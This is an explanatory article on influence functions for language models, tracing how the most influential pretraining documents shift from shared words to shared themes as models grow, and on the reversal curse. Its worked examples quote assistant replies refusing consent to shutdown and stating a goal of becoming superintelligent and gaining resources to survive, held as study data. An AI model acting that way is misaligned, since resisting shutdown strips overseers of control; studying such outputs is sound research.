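# How the most influential pretraining documents become more abstract as language models grow

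## What an influence score measures and how it is computed

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers set most of the parameters during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

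Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which documents in the corpus contributed to a given output, and influence functions are one method. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017, but for several years they took too much computation to use on large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues computed them for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the most influential documents tend to share words with the output in small models and a theme with it in larger ones. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), if a model answered by splicing together passages from its corpus, the most influential documents should contain nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they shared only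 a theme with the answer, that would suggest the model had acquired higher-level concepts.

In one example from that work, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to being shut down. The assistant declines, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. The user's text is the prompt, the reply is the completion, and the two together form a query. A document's influence score for this query is the estimated change in the log-probability of the completion if the training data contained one more copy of the document.

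The probability of a long completion is a product of many small numbers, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which is easier to work with. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A score of 1 means the probability of the whole completion is multiplied by about 2.718, a score of 0.1 means it rises by about 10.5 percent, and a negative score means it falls. Measuring these changes directly would take a separate pretraining run for every document. Influence functions avoid those runs by using a calculation on the trained model.

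### From a reweighted corpus to a formula

Training searches for parameters that make a loss small. For a document $z$ the loss is the negative log-probability of its tokens, each predicted from the ones before it:

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_t \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The training objective is the average loss over the $N$ documents in the corpus, $C(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. The gradient of a quantity, written $\nabla$, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At a minimum of $C$, all of its slopes are zero.

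Now give one document, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; C(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ is the same as adding a copy of the document to the corpus, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes a document that was already there.

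Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the effect of the extra weight by differentiating the condition for a minimum. Whatever the value of $\epsilon$, the slopes of the reweighted objective must vanish at $\theta^*(\epsilon)$:

$$\nabla C(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $C$. Therefore

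$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

With a single parameter, this is slope divided by curvature. The same document moves the parameter much less when the objective is a steep bowl than when it is a shallow one, because the rest of the corpus holds the parameter in place more strongly.

The last step goes from parameters to the completion. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, a small change in the parameters changes $f$ by $\nabla f^\top$ times that change. The document's loss is minus its log-probability, so the two minus signs cancel:

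$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \log p(z_m)$$

This is a linear approximation of the response around $\epsilon = 0$. The score is positive when making the document more probable and making the completion more probable require similar parameter changes, after $H^{-1}$ down-weights the directions in which small changes sharply increase the loss on the corpus. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every document, so it does not affect the ranking. Grosse and colleagues omit it from their scoring formula, but their interpretation of a score of 1 as a rise of one nat assumes it is included.

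### Networks that have not converged

The derivation assumes that the objective has one minimum and that training reached it. Large networks meet neither condition. Many different parameter settings fit the corpus equally well, so $H$ has flat directions and no inverse. Developers also stop training before convergence, because further training is expensive and can lead to overfitting. Away from a minimum, the objective may curve downward in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the plain formula is undefined under these conditions.

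In practice researchers make two changes. The first starts from a split of the Hessian into two parts, $H = G + R$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{(y)} J_i$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on document $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i^{(y)}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The remainder $R$ comes from the curvature of the network itself and can have either sign. Dropping $R$ leaves a matrix that never curves downward. The second change is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so that $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. (An eigenvalue is the curvature along one of a matrix's own principal directions, its eigenvectors.) The formula becomes

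$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \log p(z_m)$$

with all gradients taken at the final weights $\theta^s$, converged or not.

This looks like a patch on a broken formula. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that it is also the first-order solution of a different problem, which they named the proximal Bregman response function:

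$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $h(\theta,x_i)$ stands for the network's outputs on document $i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is the gap between the loss and its tangent at the current outputs:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s)$$

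The usual loss for language models is convex in the outputs, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero at the current outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that both penalty terms are therefore zero at $\theta^s$, which makes the final weights a minimum of the new objective regardless of where training stopped. The earlier derivation then applies. The slope of $D_i$ with respect to the outputs is zero at $\theta^s$, so the remainder $R$ is zero and no longer has to be dropped. The last term contributes $\lambda I$.

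An influence score estimates how the probability of a completion would change if the trained model were adjusted slightly to fit a particular document better. The adjustment keeps the model's weights, and its predictions on the rest of the corpus, close to what they were.

An influence score can differ a great deal from the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues removed random training images of handwritten digits from several small networks and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. For a plain multilayer network, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with further training from the finished weights, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. In a two-layer transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the largest part of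 the discrepancy came from stopping training early, because retraining then mixes the effect of dropping an example with the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues reasonably call that second effect a nuisance, and the proximal Bregman response may be better to study because it avoids it. But training from a different starting point can also produce a different network, and a calculation around one set of weights cannot account for that.

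Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their estimates to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise treats influence as a response to up-weighting a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, who traced mathematical reasoning to pretraining documents, describe their scores in terms of retraining and ran retraining experiments in support, but the formula alone estimates only the effect of a small change in a document's weight. Retraining is also an imperfect standard because the effect of leaving one example out is highly sensitive to randomness in the training run, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026). They and others have since questioned the accuracy of the scores on further grounds.

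### EK-FAC

For a model with 52 billion parameters, $G$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLPs, which hold most of the parameters, and treated everything else as fixed. They acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns.

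The first simplification treats different weight matrices as independent. This sets every entry of $G$ that links two matrices to zero, leaving a separate block for each matrix.

At a single token position within a block, the weight matrix $W$ takes a vector of activations $a$, the layer's internal description of the text up to that point, and returns $s = Wa$. Backpropagation gives an error signal $\delta$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to each entry of $s$. The gradient for $W$ is $\delta a^\top$, the matrix of every entry of $\delta$ times every entry of $a$. Flattened into a vector, this gradient is the Kronecker product $a \otimes \delta$.

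For the curvature estimate, the tokens to predict come from the model's own output distribution and not from the corpus. With that choice $G$ for the block equals the average of the gradient times its own transpose, and K-FAC, the simpler ancestor of EK-FAC, splits this average in two:

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = A\otimes S$$

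$A$ is the covariance of the activations (without subtracting the mean) and $S$ is that of the error signals. The split would be exact if activations and error signals were independent. Because they are not, K-FAC cannot represent input patterns that produce both high activations and large errors, as Hong and colleagues observe. The split makes the matrices much smaller. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a block of $10^{16}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have $10^8$ each, and the inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$.

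The last step corrects the eigenvalues. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$, and that product is generally wrong. EK-FAC keeps the directions, $Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S$, and measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients $g$:

$$\Lambda_{kk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\top g)_k^2\big], \qquad (G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top$$

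In a transformer, the gradient for each sequence is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as though tokens were independent, then used the summed gradients to compute $\Lambda$. They set the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer.

It is unclear how much the correction matters. Hong and colleagues, working with small networks on 1,797 images of digits, found that better curvature estimates consistently gave better influence scores, and that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC, but they also worked with compressed gradients, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. EK-FAC leaves the directions uncorrected and still assumes that layers do not interact. According to *Better Training Data Attribution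 via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), researchers also usually sample the model's predictions only once per input for efficiency, which adds another source of error.

### The 2023 check against the proximal Bregman response

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on the local problem because retraining was too expensive and because they agreed with Bae and colleagues that it was not the right target. They began with networks small enough for the local problem to be solved accurately, using two regression datasets and three image datasets. For each of ten test examples per dataset, they computed the influence scores of 500 random training examples and correlated the scores with the proximal Bregman response.

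EK-FAC was compared with two other methods. LiSSA, the older of these, applies the inverse curvature iteratively and often needs thousands of steps for each query. The other method takes a plain dot product between gradients, which amounts to replacing $G$ with the identity matrix. EK-FAC and LiSSA both outperformed the dot product on every task, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA while being orders of magnitude faster over several queries.

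The same pattern held for five queries, including the shutdown request, on a language model with 810 million parameters, where a long run of ordinary optimization approximated the exact response. The rankings also differed visibly. For the shutdown query, the top document under the plain dot product was a passage about the pockets and pouches of a craft project, while the top documents under EK-FAC at least shared words with the query.

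This is good evidence that the approximation works at 810 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues made no such comparison for the three larger models, which have 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. For the largest, they made a further simplification, splitting $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each to save memory. They tried block versions on the 810-million-parameter model and found a slight loss of correlation with full EK-FAC. Any comparison of top documents between model sizes therefore assumes that the method is about as accurate on the large models as on the small one.

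### A score as a product of two similarities

The formulas also show what two texts must have in common to influence each other. Take one weight matrix, one token position in the query with activation $a_q$ and error signal $\delta_q$, and one position in the document with $a_m$ and $\delta_m$. Under K-FAC without damping, and leaving out $1/N$, the score is

$$(a_q\otimes\delta_q)^\top(A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1})(a_m\otimes\delta_m) = \big(a_q^\top A^{-1}a_m\big)\,\big(\delta_q^\top S^{-1}\delta_m\big)$$

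The first bracket measures how similar the activations are, and the second measures how similar the error signals are. For whole texts, the score is the sum of these products over all pairs of positions and all matrices. Without the curvature weights, the identity is a standard way to compute gradient products efficiently. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a sum over token pairs, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls it the ghost dot-product.

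An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the weighting works. Suppose the first activation is large in nearly all text, with a mean square of 4, while the second is usually small, with a mean square of 0.25, but responds when someone pleads to be allowed to go on. Then $A^{-1}$ multiplies the first coordinate by 0.25 and the second by 4. Let $S^{-1}$ multiply the two coordinates of the error signal by 1 and 2. The query position has $a_q = (2, 1)$ and $\delta_q = (0.2, 0.5)$.

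| Document position | $a_m$ | $\delta_m$ | Activation similarity | Error similarity | Score | Plain gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea in a survival story | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.4) | 4.5 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary text | (2, 0) | (0.1, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Plea, different continuation | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.1) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

For the survival story, the activation similarity is $0.25\cdot2\cdot1 + 4\cdot1\cdot1 = 4.5$ and the error similarity is $0.2\cdot0.1 + 2\cdot0.5\cdot0.4 = 0.42$. The story ranks first because the curvature weights discount matches on the feature that is active everywhere. Without the weights, the ordinary text would rank first because it matches the query on that feature. In the last row, the activations match as well as before, but the document's next token requires an unrelated change in the layer's output, so the score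 is zero.

This calculation doesn't require the texts to share a word. The activation at a position depends on everything the network has read so far, and two passages with different vocabulary can produce similar vectors. The embedding layer, the table at the bottom of the network that holds one vector per token, is different. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, point out that a text has a nonzero gradient there only for words it contains, so two texts can interact in that layer only through shared words. They found that texts with no ordinary words in common can still interact through the start and end markers that many models add to every input. Through the markers alone, a sentence pair about an annoying man had a similarity of 1.15 with a pair about boring reading that shared none of its words, and −0.05 with a pair about learning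 the piano.

The factorization suggests one reason why top documents might become more abstract as models grow. If a small model's activations mostly encode which words are present, only texts with the same words will match. If a larger model has directions that represent a situation or a motive, texts on the same theme can match through those. This is a hypothesis. The factorization allows thematic influence at any model size, and the activations, $A$, $S$ and the error signals all change from one model to the next. EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues and damping also turn the single product into a weighted sum of products, one for each pair of an activation direction and an error direction, but every term still needs a match in both activations and error signals.

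### The cost of scanning a corpus

For each query, researchers first calculate $v_q = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, which takes little compute with EK-FAC, and then take the dot product of $v_q$ with the gradient of every candidate document. This order saves a great deal of work because they apply the inverse only once per query, regardless of the number of documents.

The remaining step is to compute each document's gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. Scanning the whole corpus would therefore cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for models of the time. A naive implementation would repeat the scan for every query.

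Their first remedy was to filter the documents with TF-IDF, a classical search technique that ranks documents by the tokens they share with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. Under the variant they used, in a corpus of a million documents, a token that occurs in 100 documents has a weight of about 9.2, and one that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed influence only for those. The filter takes little compute, and some of the documents it let through were informative, but it is badly suited to a study of abstraction because a document that expresses the query's idea in other words may never reach the influence calculation. If two queries have different top documents, the filter alone may explain the difference.

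The second remedy relies on the fact that a document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the corpus can serve many queries if all the vectors $v_q$ fit in memory. The full vectors do not fit, and reading stored gradients from disk was slower than computing them again. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each $v_q$. A query's gradient for one weight matrix is a sum of products $\delta a^\top$, one per token, so before the curvature step its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. That bound no longer holds after the step, but a rank-32 approximation produced negligible error in the scores. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, this means storing 640,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory together, so no filter on shared words is needed.

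The scan still covers only a sample of the corpus, and more influential documents may well lie outside that sample. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter finds. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each. Ruis and colleagues scanned 5 million documents with 100 queries for each of two models, which meant computing a billion gradient dot products and estimating more than 300 billion curvature values.

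Newer software computes influence scores with fewer resources. Liu and colleagues store each layer's gradient either in full or as its activations and error signals, depending on which takes fewer resources for the operation. They report running several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, keeps gradients in a store with a nearest-neighbor index, so later queries can search gradients that have already been computed.

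## Four model sizes compared: from shared words to shared themes

The claim that the most influential documents become more abstract as models grow comes from a study Grosse and colleagues published at the AI company Anthropic in August 2023. They used four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They found the most influential documents through unfiltered scans of the corpus.

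Some of their queries are plain sentences for a model to complete. Many others come from conversations with an early AI assistant, which ran on a larger model than any of the four and had already gone through post-training. For these queries, a score estimates how a document affects a pretrained model's chance of producing a reply that a different model wrote. The results therefore bear on how a response becomes available to a model before post-training, but they do not explain why the finished assistant gave that response and not another. Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far the patterns hold for the assistant's full-sized model.

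### Five queries at the smallest and largest size

In the shutdown query, the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the ten most influential documents all contain words or phrases from that reply. One recounts how Anglican churches in the American colonies grew used to existing without a bishop nearby. Another is about an Israeli coalition government that has lost its majority and so has no right "to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top document is a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with people and asks why they can't stay. The second follows a man dying of thirst in a desert who encounters a snake. The passage shares few words with the query, but the man also wants to go on living.

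The rest of the large model's top ten is more mixed than these two documents suggest. It includes a chatbot script full of denials of fear and anger, a household AI that refuses to unlock the front door for its owner, and an alien deciding whether humanity may live. Two others, a story about a fraudulent truck purchase and a conversation between geometric shapes, have no obvious connection to the query. Some shared phrases also remain. The alien's speech contains "continue existing", and a polemic against a US intelligence estimate contains "dependence on the continuation of", which is very close to the assistant's remark that its existence depends on the continuation of the experiment.

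In the trade query, a user proposes that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns giving way to each other. The assistant refuses, partly because such deals encourage a race to the bottom. The smallest model's top document is a comment on parody and misinformation that happens to contain the phrase "race to the bottom". The largest model's top document shares the query's subject, though it describes a different situation. It discusses how to design an AI agent's objectives so that the agent does no damage while it explores, with a cleaning robot as the example.

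In a third query, a user claims to have a condition that makes him read every statement as its opposite and asks for false information. The assistant then names Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada and lists his achievements, such as making Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, all of the top 50 documents contain keywords from the text, such as Nickelback or ball-in-a-cup. For the largest, the top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters. One is a mock news report in which the districts of a Scottish island negotiate their own Brexit deals. This is better evidence than a single striking document because it covers 50 documents at each size.

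The last two queries involve reasoning and code. The first comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out the total. The smallest model's document is from a lawsuit over the clips that were supposed to hold up an elevator car. The largest model's top document is a transcript of someone solving trigonometry exercises, and its second is about finding the total and average number of friends that four girls have. The other query is a Python program for binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Grosse and colleagues replaced its informative names with single letters. The smallest model's document repeats the letters A, B and C, while one of the largest model's top documents is a binary search in Java with ordinary names.

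Anthropic called this growth in abstraction perhaps the most striking trend in the study, but it does not appear for every kind of query. When the prompt is "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion is "the Consumer Price Index", the documents shown for the smallest and largest models both state the answer. For simple facts like this one, the top 100 documents often contain the necessary information at every model size. For famous quotations, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 all contain the quotation almost word for word at every size. The top documents become more abstract with model size mainly when the model has to compose a response that the corpus does not contain.

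Matches on stock phrases might also fade because of how the scores are calculated. At the network's output, the error signal for the correct token equals 1 minus the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a small model gives "bottom" a probability of 0.4 after "a race to the", while a large model gives it 0.99. The errors are 0.6 and 0.01. If the phrase appears in both query and document, the product of the two errors is 3,600 times larger in the small model, before the curvature weights adjust it. Lexical matches could therefore drop down the ranking partly because the large model has almost nothing left to learn from the phrase. That would be a real difference between the models, but distinct from the growth of higher-level concepts, and comparing the document pairs cannot separate the two.

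### How far the selection of examples affects the result

The published pairs are examples that the researchers chose, usually with one or two documents per model and only for the smallest and largest sizes. They also applied a filter to the ranked lists. A document's score can be split into one part per token. If $a$ is the list of these parts, the filter uses the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

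The ratio is 1 when all the influence comes from a single token. When $n$ tokens contribute equally, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens, 0.58 for three and 0.04 for all 512. Grosse and colleagues marked a document as spurious if the ratio was above two thirds, so the filter removes documents whose influence comes almost entirely from one or two tokens. They added the filter because such documents often looked irrelevant to the query. They left open whether these documents reflect an error in the algorithm or a genuine pattern of influence.

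If the filter removed many documents that match the query on only one or two tokens from the large model's lists, those lists would look more thematic than they are. The published scores allow a partial check. At 52 billion parameters, the filter removed the top document for the binary search query, but nothing that ranked above the documents shown for the trade and inflation queries. At 810 million, it removed more. The document shown for inflation scored 0.122, while six others scored between 0.151 and 0.19, so the filter must have removed at least those six. For the clips problem, the researchers also skipped five documents that mostly repeat tokens such as "add". In these cases, the selection made the small model's documents look more sensible, which works against the claim that influential documents become more abstract as models grow. The inflation example also depends on the filter,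 because only one of the six higher-scoring documents clearly refers to the Consumer Price Index.

Those unfiltered lists come from a study with crowdworkers recruited through the company Surge AI. The workers read the six most influential documents for each of seven queries at three model sizes, all but the 22-billion-parameter one. They summarized each document and described in about a sentence how it related to the query. They found most of the documents relevant, but the researchers may have encouraged this by telling them in the instructions that the excerpts may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. One worker suggested that website code was related to a problem about babysitting pay because the code contained dollar signs.

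The workers did not rate abstraction. Their descriptions do make it possible to count how many of the six documents have a given feature:

| Query | Feature counted | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet fired without gravity or air | Discusses physics or a bullet's flight | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | Is about *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
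| How to measure inflation | Refers to the Consumer Price Index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The first US president | Mentions George Washington | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | Contains a calculation or math problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Binary search | Is clearly code or markup | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Trade between modules | Discusses artificial intelligence | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The counts support the trend for the babysitting, binary search and trade queries, which require a model to calculate, write code or make a judgment. For the bullet and Mount Doom queries, the smallest model's documents are as relevant as the largest model's. For the first president query, the smallest model's documents are more relevant. An article about *Doctor Who* tops the largest model's list, and its only apparent link to the query is that it mentions the first of a series. The progression isn't steady either. The 6.4-billion-parameter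 model has the least relevant documents for several queries, including one on lava flows for the inflation query and two on rowing machines for the bullet query.

These counts are rough because the descriptions are short and the lists include documents that the filter would remove. A document can also be relevant without having an abstract connection to the query. For the bullet query, one of the smallest model's documents is relevant because it contains the user's question almost word for word. Grosse and colleagues had no numerical measure of abstraction, so their study cannot establish how much abstraction grows, or whether it grows at each step in model size.

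### English documents and translated queries

A test with translations comes closer to a controlled comparison. If documents match a query by meaning, they should keep some of their influence when the query is in another language. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, along with the statement that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. For each model, they took the ten English documents with the most influence on the English version of a query and measured the influence of the same documents on the translations.

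In the model with 810 million parameters, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence increased gradually with model size and was much stronger in the largest model. Overlapping words can hardly explain this, because an English document shares very little text with a Korean query apart from details such as the English speaker labels in the shutdown prompt. This comparison across languages is also the only one that measures abstraction the same way in all four models.

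The test is small, with two queries and a separate set of ten documents for each model, and the results appear only as shaded cells. The smallest model's documents for the shutdown query matched it through English phrases, so there was little meaning to carry over into Korean. This problem affects the water query less, because documents that influence a simple fact usually contain that fact at every model size. The smallest model may also have known too little Korean or Turkish to connect the translations with anything, in which case the result would reflect how well each model had learned those languages as much as how abstractly it represents an idea. The researchers did not search for influential documents in Korean or Turkish, so the test does not show whether those would have ranked above the English ones.

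### Middle layers and thematic matches

An influence score is the sum of contributions from each layer of the model. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over the top 500 documents for each of 50 random queries. On average, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed almost equally.

The distribution of influence across layers varied a good deal between queries. For simple facts and memorized quotations, most of the influence was in the upper layers. For math, code and translation, most was in the middle layers. For replies in which the assistant played a character, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers. The smallest model had roughly similar profiles for facts, quotations and translation, but no clear profile for math and code. The researchers suggest that this reflects weaker generalization in those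 areas.

They then ranked documents by the influence from one third of the layers at a time. In one query, the assistant says its goal is to become superintelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top document for the upper layers was a management text about organizations that learn fast enough to survive and thrive. For the middle layers, it was an essay on why a machine with a fixed purpose would want to preserve its own existence. For the lower layers, it was a piece of futurism containing the phrase "fake superintelligent video".

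The inflation query gave the same pattern. The top documents for the upper and lower layers both contain "Consumer Price Index", one in an explanation of retail inflation in India and the other in a report on monthly US figures. The top document for the middle layers is a guide to economic indicators that covers the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence but doesn't mention the index. It is the most thematic of the three but the least useful for learning the answer, so a more thematic document isn't necessarily a better source for the completion.

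A plausible explanation is that influence depends on the product of two similarities, one between activations and one between error signals. Activations in the lower layers are still close to the words the model has just read, and error signals in the upper layers depend closely on the exact token that comes next. The middle layers are furthest from both, so documents can match there without sharing either the preceding words or the next token. Much earlier work computed influence only on the final layer to save time, so it would probably have missed most of these matches. But the evidence for particular documents comes from two published queries on the largest model, and the researchers re-ranked only the 10,000 documents with the highest overall scores. A document that matches strongly only in the middle layers may have been left out.

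### What happens when the order is reversed

Thematic matching is sharply limited by word order. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential documents for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name, even in the larger models, where the wording of the documents varied considerably.

To test this, they wrote artificial documents about a fictional country, using the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Documents that expressed the fact in other words had a strong influence as long as the name came last. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost nothing. Changes in meaning generally weakened it, so giving the name a different office would be expected to do so too. Putting the name first also sharply reduced the influence, although the document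 still expressed the same fact. Deleting the rest of the reversed sentence did not change the remaining influence, which showed that it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. An invented substance called Gleem, made of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same result.

This is because a high score needs a match in both activations and error signals at the same position. Just before the name in the query, the activation represents the presidency of Astrobia and the error signal favors "Zorald". A document that mentions the presidency first has a position where both match. In a reversed document, the error signal favors "Zorald" at the beginning, before the model has read anything about Astrobia. By the time the activations represent the presidency, the name has already appeared and the next token is something else. At each position, at least one of the two similarities is small. The exception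 is inside the name, where "Pfaff" follows "Zorald" in either order, which accounts for the remaining influence.

Grosse and colleagues give a similar explanation. A model starts processing the text it has read in its lower layers and forms detailed predictions in its upper ones. Because the layers have separate weights, learning to predict a name does not change how the model represents that name when reading it.

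Translation has the same limitation. For a query that translates an English paragraph into Mandarin, most of the top 100 documents had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. The researchers report that putting the Mandarin first lowered the scores by at least a factor of ten. The one example they print in full shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English added little when it came second. The effect of order was consistent across model sizes. A larger model can connect an idea across different wording and even different languages, but a document's influence still depends on text like the prompt coming before text like the completion.

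Over a full training run, a model might still learn to generalize across word orders in ways that influence scores don't capture. Testing this requires actually training a model.

### The reversal curse from 2023 to 2026

Berglund, Tong and colleagues ran such a test in *The Reversal Curse* (September 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, always with the name and description in the same order. When questions followed that order, the 175-billion-parameter model answered 96.7 percent correctly for facts that put the description first and 50.0 percent for facts that put the name first. When questions reversed the order, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 percent.

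When tested on reversed facts, models given a description assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. This was true at all four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Training on other facts in both orders did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure concerns what training on a sentence stores in the weights.

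The two studies support each other because their weaknesses are different. As Berglund and colleagues point out, their experiment used fine-tuning and artificial data, while the influence study examined pretraining but relied on a series of approximations and on private models. They also found a gap in what GPT-4 already knew. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

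*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more data does not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and many of them appear in only one order even among trillions of tokens. The researchers trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order. This considerably improved performance on reversed questions, but it works by adding the missing order to the training data.

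In 2026, standard next-token training still fails in this way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and held back the reverse of some others. With ordinary training, accuracy on the missing reversals was near zero, including for Gemma-3 4B, a pretrained model from Google. They also trained models to predict a complete fact after seeing it with some words masked. This raised accuracy to 45.0 percent on invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to zero if they never masked the name that answers the reversed question.

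This suggests that the method works by giving the model practice in the reverse direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A linear classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although a nonlinear connection remains possible. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* also attributes the asymmetry to a lack of reverse practice, because a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a left-to-right model to predict B from A but does not directly train it to predict A from B.

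Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute that this is a fundamental limit. They added statements that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. A fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the added statements.

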